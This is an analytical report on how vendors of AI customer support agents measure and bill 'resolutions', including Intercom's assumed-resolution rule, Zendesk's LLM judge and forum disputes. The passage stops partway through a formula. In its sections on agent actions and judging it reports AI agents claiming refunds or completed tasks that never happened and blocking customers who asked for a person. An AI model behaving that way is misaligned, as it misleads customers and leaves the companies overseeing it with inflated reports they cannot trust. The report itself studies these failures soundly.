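# What vendor success metrics for AI customer support agents leave out

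## How automated customer support is counted and paid for

An AI customer support agent is software that answers a company's customers in place of a person. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write text of its own. Many agents can also reissue a bank card, change a booking or pay a refund. Intercom, Zendesk, Salesforce and other vendors sell this software to deploying companies, which are the shops, banks, airlines and public bodies that use it to serve their customers by chat, email or telephone. The deploying company's staff take the contacts that the software does not handle or cannot finish.

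Vendors report how well the software works with a few percentages, most often deflection, containment or resolution rates, and many now bill by the same counts. These rates mostly record that the customer stopped writing or that no staff member joined the conversation. Checking whether the answer was right and the refund arrived is a separate task and usually costs more.

### From question to closed conversation

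Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine* describes how Fin, the company's support agent, usually handles a customer's message. The software first filters out requests it should not answer and rewords the message to make it easier to search with. It then searches the deploying company's help articles, past conversations and customer data, and passes the most relevant material to the language model along with the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model writes an answer or a clarifying question, or starts an action in another system. Before an answer is sent, a final check compares it with the question and the deploying company's documents. If a step fails its safety requirements, the software sends the customer a message that it cannot answer and transfers the conversation to staff, which is called a handoff. The final check does not test whether the documents themselves are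 correct, so an answer based on an out-of-date refund policy can pass.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank built the part of its support agent that takes actions. The language model repeatedly picks a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. A tool is a small function with access to a real system, such as delivery tracking or the service that reissues cards, and a support agent often has between five and fifteen. Engineers also turn the written procedures that staff follow into ordered steps. For a card that never arrived, the support agent fetches the delivery data, asks questions suited to the type of address, and offers a replacement if the problem is still unresolved. It may confirm an outcome only after the tool has returned an explicit success, because a language model can write that a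 refund is on its way even when there is no refund.

A conversation with an AI support agent ends either with a handoff to staff or without one. When there is no handoff, the customer may say thank you, close the window, or stop typing until the session times out. If the customer leaves without comment, the log looks much the same whether they were satisfied, misinformed or fed up.

### One thousand contacts

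An invented example makes the measures easier to compare. A retailer receives 1,000 contacts in a week. Of these, 100 go straight to staff and 900 get an answer from the support agent. Among the 900, 300 customers then ask for staff, and 600 conversations end without staff. The 600 divide as follows:

- 350 are solved cases: the answer was correct, any promised action took place and the problem ended;
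- 100 customers believe a wrong answer;
- 90 customers give up;
- 60 customers return by phone or email about the same issue.

| Measure | Formula | In the example | A good figure is compatible with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | conversations that began with the support agent and ended without staff ÷ all contacts | 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60% | wrong answers, customers who gave up, returns through another channel |
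| Automation rate | contacts (or orders, or messages) completed without staff ÷ all of them | 60%, counting contacts | the same failures, and staff work out of the customer's sight |
| Resolution rate | conversations that the vendor's rules count as settled ÷ conversations the support agent answered | 600 ÷ 900 = 66.7%, if every ending without staff counts | any failure that the rules let through |
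| Deflection rate | staff contacts avoided ÷ staff contacts expected without the support agent | 390 ÷ 850 = 45.9% | wrong answers, customers who gave up, a bad estimate of what would have happened |
| First-contact resolution | conversations settled without staff and without a return in a set period ÷ conversations the support agent answered | 540 ÷ 900 = 60%, if silence counts | wrong answers that nobody has noticed, customers who gave up |
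| Recontact rate (low is good) | conversations followed by a return about the same issue ÷ conversations that ended without staff | 60 ÷ 600 = 10% | the same, and returns that the company cannot match to the first contact |
| Customer satisfaction score | sum of survey scores ÷ number of customers who replied | depends on who replies | unhappy customers who skip the survey, wrong answers that nobody has noticed |
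| Solved cases | cases the support agent solved ÷ all contacts | 350 ÷ 1,000 = 35% | failures among the other 65% |

The 60% and 66.7% rates have the same numerator of 600 conversations. They differ only because the denominator of the 60% rate includes the 100 contacts that went straight to staff.

The numerator of a resolution rate varies more. For its own help site, Salesforce defines a resolution as an interaction that ended without a handoff, which is the same as containment, and tracks customer-confirmed resolutions separately. Microsoft's *Agent business value metrics reference* counts a session as resolved if the customer answers yes to a closing question, or if the customer doesn't answer but the software's logic determined that the session succeeded. Microsoft counts a session as abandoned if it times out after 60 minutes with neither a resolution nor a handoff, so the 90 customers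 who gave up could be counted as either resolved or abandoned. Intercom also counts a resolution when a customer doesn't reply after an answer, while Zendesk (2026) has a second AI model confirm each resolution it charges for.

*Automated resolution rate* (Marshall, 2026), a marketing guide for the vendor Zendesk, uses a much stricter definition. It requires correct information, a finished task and no follow-up, and excludes abandoned chats and customers who gave up. By this definition, the retailer's rate is 350 out of 900, or 38.9%.

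### Contacts avoided and customers who return

Deflection, the number of contacts that automation kept from reaching staff, matters most for a staffing budget. It cannot be counted from logs alone because it depends on an estimate of what customers would otherwise have done. Suppose that 150 of the 600 would never have contacted staff, because they would have found a help page or dropped the matter, and that the 60 who returned are not among them. The support agent then avoided 600 − 150 − 60 = 390 staff contacts. Staff would have received 850 contacts without the software and received 460 with it (100 + 300 + 60), which is also a difference of 390. Microsoft defines deflection as the share of requests that self-service resolved without escalation. This definition doesn't include an estimate of what customers would otherwise have done, so a company using it could report all 600 as deflected.

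Salesforce's help site gives some idea of how far resolved conversations can outnumber the support cases they prevent. VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%* reported that Agentforce, the company's support agent, passed one million conversations in about nine months and resolved 84% of queries, while the number of support cases fell by 5%. Tableau, a Salesforce subsidiary, gives the same 5% alongside two different resolution rates, "more than 85%" and "nearly 80%". Salesforce says its support team receives around two million requests a year. Five per cent of nine months' requests is about 75,000, while about 840,000 conversations counted as resolved. The comparison is rough, since product changes or growth could have pushed cases up, but the size of the difference suggests that most of those conversations would never have become support cases.

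First-contact resolution and recontact better reflect what happened to the customer, if the company can recognise the same person on another channel. Microsoft counts repeat contacts within seven days. According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, Zendesk counts conversations rather than people and treats one person's visits over several channels as separate interactions. Under that rule alone, the retailer's 60 returning customers would not reduce the support agent's resolution count.

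An AI agent's recontact rate should also be compared with the rate for human staff. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 chats from a randomised experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. Staff handled more than 90% of the chats, yet in 43% of all chats the customer contacted support again about the same issue within seven days.

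Customers rated only 17% of those chats. When a support agent took over standard chats under staff supervision, ratings for those chats fell substantially but recontact hardly changed, so a manager who tracked only recontact would have missed the drop. Surveys can also make service look better than it is, because the 100 customers who believe a wrong answer have no reason yet to give a low score. A company can also raise its survey scores by sending hard cases to staff, which lowers its automation rate. Gupta and colleagues call this the usual trade-off, but Nubank's card-delivery service improved on earlier versions by 37 percentage points in survey score and 29 points in the share resolved without staff. A rising automation rate is therefore not in itself a sign of bad service.

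### From a report to a bill

Companies that deploy AI agents budget with the same numbers that vendors use to sell them. Zendesk's product page, *Self-improving AI agents built for resolution*, includes a savings calculator with a field for the buyer's target automation rate. Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact Of Zendesk* (2025), which Zendesk commissioned, estimated that automatically resolving 30% of inquiries was worth $6.5 million over three years to a composite company based on customer interviews. The savings come from work that staff no longer do, so the accuracy of such a budget depends on the estimate of deflection.

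Investors also see these figures. *Salesforce's AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (Fisher, 2026) describes an earnings call where Salesforce reported 4 million inquiries "autonomously handled" alongside its results. In June 2026 Salesforce agreed to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion, and *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* (Carter, 2026) cites Fin's average resolution rate when describing what Salesforce would get. Carter also points out that Agentforce's growing revenue shows that companies are spending money on it, but not whether a customer's billing problem stayed solved three days later.

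Business software has mostly been priced at a fixed sum per user or by usage. Under outcome pricing, the company deploying the software pays for each counted result, such as a resolution. Fin claims to have introduced this pricing, and a testimonial on its site dates the launch to early 2023. Intercom now charges $0.99 per outcome and counts both resolutions and some handoffs as outcomes. Salesforce charges $2 per resolution for its prepackaged support agent, but nothing if the customer asks for a person or leaves negative feedback.

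There is a reasonable case for charging by outcome. A vendor paid per user earns the same whether or not the software works, and a vendor paid per message earns more from a long and useless exchange. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) describes revenue under the earlier per-resolution model as "directly tied to Fin's performance". Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026), from another vendor that prices by outcome, adds that a vendor that fails to deliver loses customers and margin. Sierra concedes that the model works only where the software is highly autonomous and clearly caused the result.

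What the retailer pays for depends on which event triggers the charge. If it pays $1 for every conversation that ends without staff, the week's bill is $600, or $1.71 per solved case. The vendor earns $1 for each of the 100 customers who believe a wrong answer, and would have earned nothing if the system had flagged its uncertainty and transferred them to staff. Companies may eventually leave a vendor over such errors, but only once they discover them.

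Under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure becomes less trustworthy once people have something to gain from raising it. This can happen without bad faith. According to VentureBeat, Salesforce's team at first celebrated a handoff rate of only 1%. Then they read the conversations and found that frustrated customers wanted a person and the AI support agent kept getting in the way. Salesforce changed its approach, and the rate rose to about 5%.

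### What vendors currently claim

Fin advertises an average resolution rate of 76% across more than 12,000 customers, and two million resolutions a week. In March 2026, Intercom reported an average of 67% across more than 7,000 teams, so the two averages cover different groups of companies as well as different months.

Salesforce claims that Agentforce has resolved more than 63% of over five million conversations on Salesforce's own help site. In June 2026, it had claimed 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on the same site. If both figures used the same definition, Agentforce would have resolved only about a fifth of the conversations added between the two claims. It seems more likely that Salesforce changed what it counts, and the company describes its metrics as "evolving".

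Zendesk's advertised automation rate of 80% or more is more a target than an average. The figure appears in the title of Zendesk's *Automate 80%+ of interactions with AI agents*, and the product page with the calculator supports it with one customer's "automation rate" of 80%. The composite company in the Forrester study reached 30%. In *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), Zendesk warned customers that their automated resolution rate might rise in May because the formula had begun to include a wider range of conversations.

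Nobody can rank these products by these figures, because the definitions and the mix of contacts differ. Carter notes that password resets and order lookups should not be averaged with billing disputes and cancellations. Some vendors make a similar complaint. *What is automated resolution?* (2026), from Ada, which sells a competing support agent, says that headline rates almost never show whether the customer got what they came for. In Ada's survey report, *Consumers aren't anti-AI, they're anti-bad customer service*, only one consumer in four described their issue as fully resolved without a human. That figure comes from the people who were asking for help, but a survey of consumers in general cannot correct any one vendor's 76%.

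## Intercom Fin and the customer who does not reply

Fin's advertised resolution rate of 76% includes customers who read an answer and never wrote back. Intercom's help pages explain when that silence counts as a resolution and when the company using Fin pays for it. Salesforce (2026) calls the company it is buying "Fin, formerly Intercom", though many of the help pages still use the old name. It expects to complete the purchase in the fourth quarter of its 2027 financial year.

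### When silence counts

Intercom counts a resolution only if Fin has given an actual answer, not just replied to a greeting. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, an Intercom help page, Intercom then records a confirmed resolution if the customer writes something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped". If the customer asks a follow-up question or asks for a person, the issue is still open. If the customer leaves without asking for more help, Intercom records an assumed resolution, and the deploying company pays the same price as for a confirmed one.

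On Fin's pricing page, Intercom defines leaving as 24 hours without a message after the last answer. Castellanos, Daw and colleagues (2024) describe how hard it is to choose such a cut-off for chats with human staff. A long wait ties up staff, while a short one risks angering customers who are still there. Software can wait a day at very little expense. Phone calls have no waiting period, and Intercom counts an outcome if Fin answered at least one question before the call ended.

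Intercom removes a resolution from the bill if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period. This safeguard only works for people who go back to the same thread. As evidueMaker (2026) points out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a discussion on Intercom's customer forum, someone who finds the answer useless and emails three days later starts a new conversation, and the first one still counts as resolved.

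When a customer stops replying, Intercom's charge depends on Fin's last message. Suppose a customer writes that an order hasn't arrived, then closes the window after Fin replies. If Fin asked for the order number, Intercom records the conversation as abandoned and doesn't charge for it. If Fin gave the shop's usual delivery times, Intercom records an assumed resolution after 24 hours and charges for it. When a customer is about to leave, a vendor paid this way therefore earns more from a general answer than from a question that might have led to a useful one.

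Intercom acknowledges that a customer who is frustrated with an answer and leaves counts as an assumed resolution, for which it charges $0.99. It charges nothing if the software detects the frustration and transfers the customer to staff, and it advises deploying companies to set up rules for this.

Intercom is less consistent about charging for conversations in which the customer asks for a person. Sher writes that Intercom never charges when a customer explicitly asks for one, but the same page later lists an exception for companies that have Fin collect information before the transfer. If a customer asks for a person and then stops replying after Fin requests details, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. The pricing page for companies that use Fin with another vendor's help desk does not include this exception.

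*AI Resolution Rate*, Fin's guide for buyers, holds other vendors to a stricter standard than Intercom applies to Fin. It criticises measures that record a success when a customer "receives a vague answer, and simply leaves", and it advises buyers to ask whether a vendor counts inactivity timeouts as resolutions. It also claims that Fin counts only "genuine, positive resolutions". According to Intercom's help pages, however, Fin's count can include a customer who gets a vague answer and leaves, because 24 hours of inactivity can count as a resolution.

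### From resolutions to outcomes

Until March 2026, Intercom charged only for resolutions. On 12 March it began charging for "outcomes", which also include some handoffs to staff. Companies that deploy Fin can write Procedures, which are sets of steps for a particular type of case, such as a disputed payment. If a Procedure ends in a handoff that the company built into it, Intercom charges $0.99.

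Intercom justifies the change by arguing that some cases should end with a person. A company's policy may require staff to approve a subscription change or a disputed transaction after Fin has gathered the facts and updated the records. Under the old pricing, Intercom charged nothing for that work and had no financial reason to build software that hands cases over to staff well.

According to Intercom, a handoff is now a billable outcome if it follows guidance the deploying company wrote inside a Procedure, but free if it follows an escalation rule the company set for the whole account. The customer might not notice a difference between the two. Handoffs are also free when the customer asks for a person or when a Procedure fails.

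| How the conversation goes | Intercom's label | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | Confirmed resolution | $0.99 |
| The customer gets an answer and is silent for 24 hours | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| The customer leaves after a Procedure is complete | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Staff step in after an answer, before the customer asks for more help | Resolution | $0.99 |
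| A Procedure ends in a planned handoff | Procedure handoff | $0.99 |
| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | Resolution deducted | None |
| The customer ignores a clarifying question | Abandoned | None |
| Fin cannot answer and transfers the customer to staff | Escalation | None |

Intercom charges at most once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers. Fin also does sales work, and Intercom charges $0.99 when it turns away an unsuitable prospect and $9.99 when it finds a suitable one. Companies that keep another vendor's help desk pay a base fee of $49 a month, which includes 50 resolutions, and $0.99 for each further outcome.

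The resolution rate excludes Procedure handoffs, so the number of outcomes on an invoice no longer shows how many conversations ended without staff.

The retailer with 1,000 contacts would pay $0.99 for each of the 600 conversations that ended without staff, provided that Fin's last message in each was an answer. The bill would be $594, or $1.70 for each of the 350 solved cases. That includes $59.40 for the 60 customers who came back by phone or email. If all 60 had returned to the original chat instead, the bill would have been $534.60, or $1.53 per solved case.

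### The same 250 resolutions at a higher rate

In June and July 2026, Intercom changed how it calculates Fin's resolution rate without changing what it counts as a resolution. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* explains the change with a hypothetical company that had 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750 of them but had the opportunity to answer in only 500, and it resolved 250.

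| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement rate (conversations Fin was involved in ÷ all conversations) | 750 ÷ 1,000 = 75% | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% |
| Resolution rate (resolved conversations ÷ conversations Fin was involved in) | 250 ÷ 750 = 33% | 250 ÷ 500 = 50% |
| Automation rate (resolved conversations ÷ all conversations) | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% |

Intercom calls the 250 conversations that were left out of the denominator "Fin Constrained". In the example, the company had instructed Fin to pass all 250 to staff. Intercom lists other common reasons: a workflow that starts before Fin can answer, a usage limit, a staff member who steps in, or a customer who says "Hi" and never asks anything.

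Intercom's reason is that these conversations distorted both the involvement rate and the resolution rate, which made it hard to see how Fin was performing. That is fair if the aim is to judge Fin's answers. If a bank's policy is to send every fraud report to staff, those reports shouldn't count as failures of the software. Intercom also now shows companies that use Fin why it was constrained, which they could not see before.

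The new rate is less useful for judging the service as a whole. It leaves out customers who ask for a person before asking a question, some of whom may do so because of an earlier bad answer. It can also rise when Fin does less. Suppose the company in the example sends billing disputes straight to staff. These make up 100 of the 500 conversations that Fin could answer, and Fin had been resolving 30 of them. The resolution rate then rises from 50% to 55% (220 ÷ 400), while the automation rate falls from 25% to 22%.

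The automation rate is a better measure of workload because its denominator is all conversations. It still can't show how many customers got what they needed, because its numerator includes assumed resolutions.

New accounts have used the new definition since 25 June, and Intercom moved existing accounts over between 1 and 8 July. Companies could switch their standard dashboards back to the old figures until 3 August. Existing custom reports still use the old definition, so one company can have two resolution rates for the same month.

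These rates are easy to confuse. Fin's own guide gives the 76% average as a resolution rate, but Salesforce's announcement of the purchase says Fin resolves an average of 76% "of support volume", which would make the figure an automation rate. That is unlikely given Fin's benchmarks from May 2026, in which the ten best-performing companies in each industry averaged an automation rate of 78% and a resolution rate of 85%. An average automation rate of 76% for all customers would put ordinary users almost level with the best.

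A change of denominator might also explain part of the rise in Fin's advertised average. According to the guide, the rate had been improving by about one percentage point a month. At that pace, the 67% that Intercom reported in March would have reached about 70% in June, when the company was advertising 76%. Excluding constrained conversations from the denominator would explain the whole difference if they had made up about 8% of the total (70 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 76). This is a guess, and the two averages also cover different groups of companies.

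### Sixteen tickets marked as resolved

A 2025 dispute on Intercom's forum gives a rare look at the conversations behind a resolution rate. The Intercom customer who started it with the post *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025) worked for a company that makes photography equipment for theme parks and museums. When the equipment fails, the venue loses money while visitors queue, so the company's staff would step in as soon as they saw Fin suggest the wrong repair. Intercom would then count the conversation as resolved by Fin because the venue had not yet asked for a person. During a server outage, bosbeest's colleagues replied to everyone affected, and the company paid about a dollar for each of those conversations.

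According to bosbeest, Intercom says it designed the rule to prevent abuse. Otherwise, a company could avoid every charge by having staff send a message after each correct answer, before the customer could confirm that it helped. Any vendor that charges by outcome has this problem. Another forum member suggested that Intercom could monitor how often staff override Fin and investigate companies with unusually high rates. An Intercom support engineer agreed that stepping in was "good judgment, not something to be penalized".

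At a product event on 21 May 2025, Intercom announced that it would no longer charge for a resolution if staff replied after Fin. That seemed to settle the billing issue, and *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025) turned to the resolution statistics. Fin had taken part in 40 tickets over four weeks, and Intercom had marked 16 as resolved, a rate of 40%. After reading the 16, bosbeest judged that Fin had not solved 9 of them and put its actual rate at 12.5%, but the remaining 7 tickets out of 40 give a rate of 17.5%.

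Intercom then withdrew the announcement. An employee replied in the thread that the company had described its billing incorrectly at the event. A staff reply, the employee wrote, did not cancel the charge if the customer had received an answer and not asked for more help. According to bosbeest, the promise had appeared on a large slide beside Intercom's chief product officer. The employee apologised and said that Intercom was considering changes to how it measures resolutions. The current help page still counts these conversations as resolutions, and a later poster in bosbeest's first thread wrote that only customer replies affect the clock.

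This is one small, self-selected sample from a company with unusual equipment, and the person judging the tickets was already in a dispute with Intercom. Even if the sample were random, 7 solved tickets out of 16 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 23% to 67%. The nine failures are also weak evidence about customers who went silent, because bosbeest's complaint was mainly about conversations that staff had joined.

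Another Fin user, in the thread that evidueMaker started in 2026, reported much better results from several audits at a company with about 2,000 conversations a month. The audits typically found only a handful of counted resolutions in which the customer was still struggling. In those cases, Fin had almost always given a good answer, but the customer had ignored the instructions or disliked the answer. Some customers had left and come back through another channel. An auditor who checks only whether the answer was correct would pass these conversations, even though some of the customers still had the problem.

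### What unhappy customers do

Assumed resolution would be fairly safe if nearly every dissatisfied customer spoke up. Estimates of how many complain vary widely. TTEC, a customer service company, repeats a claim that one unhappy customer in 26 complains and that 91% of those who don't complain leave. It credits both figures to the firm ThinkJar.

The National Centre for Social Research's *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024*, carried out for the UK government, covered nearly 10,000 bad experiences with goods and services. Consumers took some action in 78% of them, and in 75% of those cases they contacted the seller. The seller therefore heard from the customer in about 59% of all bad experiences, roughly 15 times the share in the ThinkJar claim.

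When consumers did nothing, 27% of the time it was because the problem wasn't serious enough, and 11% of the time it was because the problem had already gone away. Another 21% of the time, they thought that taking action would not succeed. The typical purchase in those cases was worth £189, compared with £30 where the problem seemed too minor, so some people stay silent even when more money is at stake. A customer who gives up on a support agent because they don't expect it to help would appear in Fin's figures as an assumed resolution.

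The survey doesn't cover people who have already contacted a company and received a poor answer. They have shown they are willing to ask, and another chat message takes less effort than a formal complaint. But they now have a reason to think asking won't help.

Counting the dissatisfied customers who leave for good is even harder. *Some Customers Would Rather Leave Without Saying Goodbye*, a study in *Marketing Science*, distinguishes customers who cancel their accounts from "silent" churners, who stop responding and whose departure the company never observes. Support logs don't record these silent departures either.

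*Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on silence in support chats, though it covers conversations with human staff. Across 17 companies, an average of 22% of conversations (range 3% to 70%) involved a customer who described their problem while waiting in a queue, then wrote nothing after a staff member joined. Some of these customers had left before anyone answered and others had read the answer without replying, but timestamps alone could not separate the two groups.

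For one American telecommunications company, the researchers read and labelled 650 of these conversations and trained a classifier to sort the rest. It classified 51.8% as abandoned and 48.2% as served. The company had thought 5.1% of its customers abandoned the queue, but the true figure was about 17.7%. As far as the researchers know, every company assumes that these silent customers received service, which inflates its quality figures.

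The even split does not apply to Fin. The telecommunications company's customers who left had been waiting for a person, whereas Fin replies quickly, so far fewer people should leave before they see an answer. The study still shows that a company can learn something about a customer's silence from what the customer wrote before it.

### The case for assuming success

The same data support Intercom's main defence, that many people who get help never acknowledge it. In about 12% of all conversations at the telecommunications company, the customer was served and wrote nothing more. Silence is also common after purchase advice from AI systems. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 such exchanges and found no relevant later message from the user in 49. Only one user explicitly rejected the suggestions. The study treats the final outcome as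 unknown in all 67, including those where the user replied.

Counting only confirmed resolutions would therefore make a good support agent look bad. One Fin user in bosbeest's first thread was pleased to have raised confirmed resolutions from 15% to almost 30%. Suppose that three in ten of the retailer's customers who think Fin helped them say so. That group includes the 350 whose cases were solved and the 100 who believe a wrong answer, so Intercom would record 135 confirmed resolutions, 30 of them for wrong answers. The confirmed rate would be 15% of the 900 conversations that Fin answered, about 24 percentage points below the 38.9% that were solved. Including assumed resolutions gives 66.7%, which is about 28 points too high.

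Requiring customers to confirm would give people who already have their answer another prompt, and some would click whatever closed the window. When a forum member suggested steering customers towards a particular reply, bosbeest objected that this was error-prone and not a job for support staff. In May 2025, Intercom's support team told bosbeest that it was phasing out the "That helped" and "Talk to Human" buttons, so customers who wanted to confirm would have to type a reply.

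Intercom's advertised 76% combines confirmed and assumed resolutions. Its system already records which are which, so Intercom could report the two separately, which would be more informative.

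## Zendesk and the model that judges whether a case was resolved

Like Intercom, Zendesk waits for a period without a customer follow-up, in its case 72 hours. A language model then reads the conversation and decides whether the support agent resolved the request. Zendesk says it charges the deploying company only for conversations that pass this check. The check can catch some failures that Intercom's 24-hour rule misses, but only if the text of the conversation shows signs of them.

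### Three tiers and one charge

Since 18 May 2026, Zendesk has sorted the conversations its support agent helped with into three tiers.

| Tier | What happened | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted escalation | The support agent did part of the work, such as checking the customer's identity, and staff finished the case | None |
| Contained resolution | The customer got an answer and didn't ask for more help, but the conversation failed the model's check | None |
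| Verified resolution | The customer got an answer and didn't ask for more help, and the conversation passed the check | Yes |

Zendesk puts conversations that were only small talk or standard system messages in a separate category, "unassisted" (Zendesk, 2026). The name "contained resolution" is a little confusing, because a containment rate would normally include the verified conversations too.

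Zendesk deducts each verified resolution from an allowance, a sum of money attached to the account. It tells companies to ask its sales team for current prices. Opus Research's *Zendesk Relate getting the job done with a resolution platform* (2025) gave a starting price of $1.50 per resolution, with lower prices at higher volumes, and warned that Zendesk would have to define "resolved" clearly, especially for cases with several steps.

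Separating contained from verified resolutions is an improvement. Zendesk had already stopped charging for many conversations that failed the check, but now it also reports them as a group, so a manager looking for customers who gave up can start there. Intercom would count most of these conversations as assumed resolutions and charge $0.99 for each.

### From a relevant reply to a settled request

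When Zendesk introduced this pricing in August 2024, its test was weaker. For chats, it required 72 hours of inactivity and an AI check that the reply was relevant. A relevant reply can still be useless, such as password reset instructions for someone whose account is locked for a different reason. Just before the tiers arrived, Zendesk applied a stricter standard to its advanced support agents by having the model judge whether the request had been "actually satisfactorily resolved". But in chat, the model made that judgment only two hours after the customer's first message, unless the company chose a longer period. The 72-hour window gives customers more time to come back.

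Customers had pressed for a stricter test from the start. In *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, Shawna11 (2024) asked Zendesk's customers for feedback during a trial period, before they had to pay under the new rules. One replied that the person had just left in about 60% of their company's automated resolutions. Another judged that only 10% of the conversations they checked were really resolved. A third read 192 conversations counted as resolved and wrote that at least 40% would have led to "serious conversations" with a staff member who had handled them that way.

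These customers were facing higher bills, and some counted a case as resolved only if the person confirmed it, which is too strict. But Zendesk accepted part of the criticism. In May 2024 it stopped counting conversations that ended with the software failing to understand the request, and in June it promised further checks before charging customers.

The rules stayed looser for automatic email replies that suggest help articles. Zendesk counted a resolution if the customer clicked on an article and nobody replied on the ticket for 72 hours. One company tested this on about 100 tickets and found that roughly 30% had not been resolved automatically. In its example, a customer wrote on a Thursday morning in a busy season and staff didn't answer until Monday, so the ticket counted as an automated resolution.

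Zendesk replied in February 2025 that more than 90% of tickets are resolved within 72 hours, and that many satisfied customers never click the button to say so. In July 2025 another customer described an article that told readers staff had to change a setting for them. Zendesk counted a resolution when readers clicked "Yes" to say the article had answered their question. The company called this expected behaviour and recommended its newer email product, which uses a model to check the outcome.

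### What the text leaves out

A transcript is enough to catch an irrelevant reply, a second question that the support agent ignored, or a customer who writes that they are fed up. It is much less useful when the support agent gives a fluent but wrong answer. Suppose a retailer accepts returns for 30 days, but the support agent tells a customer 60, and the customer says thanks and leaves. A judge without the returns policy has no reason to fail the conversation.

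An unpaid refund is even harder to detect, because a customer who expects to wait a week for the money won't complain within 72 hours. Only the payment records can show whether anyone sent it.

A vendor can give the judge more information. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes the instructions for a judge that receives the company's policy, the conversation and, where available, a rule-based check of which tools the support agent used. The judge must flag any claim by the agent to have done something if there was no earlier successful tool call. It must also judge the agent only on information the agent could see. That is a fair way to grade the software, but if the policy document is out of date, the judge will approve wrong answers based on it.

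Extra information doesn't help if the judge gives it too little weight. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated conversations in which language models acted as support agents for an airline, a retailer and a telecommunications company. After each conversation, a program compared the final state of the company's systems with what the task required. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those failures the agent claimed success in its last message. These false successes made up 45% of failures for the airline and 48% for the retailer, but only 3% for the telecommunications company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

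Advani then gave about 300 of the conversations to five judge models and included the tool results in most versions of the test. The score was the probability that a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random true success, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The best judge scored 0.64, and it scored 0.63 when Advani also gave it the full task specification, including the actions the support agent should have taken. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the work was done.

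A simple text classifier, trained on conversations with known outcomes, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so a company would need labelled examples of its own.

Advani's most striking comparison is a less reliable guide to the gap between the judges and the classifier than the scores of 0.64 and 0.83. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the reported precision figures imply that false successes were about 45% of the judge's test set and only 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its set could have found only about 22% of the false successes in it. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current ones may do better.

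### How often judges agree with people

The bank NatWest compared a model's ratings with those of its own experts. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that asks customers about suspicious payments and sends each case to the right team. Experts talked with the agent over three rounds of testing and answered yes or no on criteria such as factual accuracy and empathy. GPT-4.1 rated conversations on the same criteria.

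The model and the experts agreed 79% to 92% of the time on compliance, factual accuracy, relevance and the closing summary, though the range is 76% to 92% in the paper's conclusion. On empathy and frustration they agreed only about 60% of the time, which is poor because random guessing would match the experts half the time on a yes-or-no question. This is a problem when judging resolutions, because frustration is one of the few signs of failure that a transcript contains. None of the criteria covered whether the customer's problem had ended.

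Other results on emotion are better. In samples of 500 from the Taobao experiment, Wang and colleagues found that a model and human annotators agreed 95% of the time on empathy and 87% on the customer's sentiment. In one disagreement, the model labeled a neutral question about a payment method as annoyed because it was not given the customer's earlier contacts. Zendesk's judge could make similar mistakes if it reads one conversation at a time.

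The newest comparison, *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026), comes from Dialpad, which sells contact-centre software. It tested 22 models on real calls and other support data. The best model answered 88% of yes-or-no questions about service quality correctly. When the models had to choose a call's outcome from 30 labels, such as resolved or transferred, the highest accuracy was 55%. The best model chose the customer's reason for calling from another 30 labels with 83% accuracy, so the number of labels doesn't fully explain the lower score. It seems easier to tell why someone called than how the call turned out, though some of the gap may come from overlapping outcome labels.

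Another Dialpad test matters for any vendor that gives its judge the help articles. The models were given a customer's question and three articles, and had to identify when none of the articles answered it. The best model recognised 77% of the cases with no answer, and GPT-5.6-Luna recognised 28%. Laskar and colleagues also tested judges that received policies and tool logs, but scored those judges against two stronger models, not people, so a mistake shared by all the models would count as agreement.

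Judges can also react to things that should not matter. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts of conversations with staff. They made pairs that differed only in a detail, such as the staff member's name, the politeness of the wording or a note about past performance. They used another model to check that edits to the text kept its meaning. Each tested model then answered yes-or-no questions about the quality of the staff member's work.

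Depending on the model, the verdict changed in 5.4% to 13.0% of pairs, and in up to 16.4% when the model was shown past performance. Telling the models to be fair helped only a little. A model may also change its answer when it reads the same text twice, so some of these changes may not be bias. Gender and past scores matter less when the worker is software, but tone still matters. A vendor could raise its verified count without solving more cases by making the support agent sound warmer.

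### Six hundred conversations, 429 verified

Two error rates determine what a verified count is worth. Sensitivity is the share of solved cases that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unsolved cases that it rejects. Then:

- verified = sensitivity × solved + (1 − specificity) × unsolved
- unsolved share of verified = (1 − specificity) × unsolved ÷ verified

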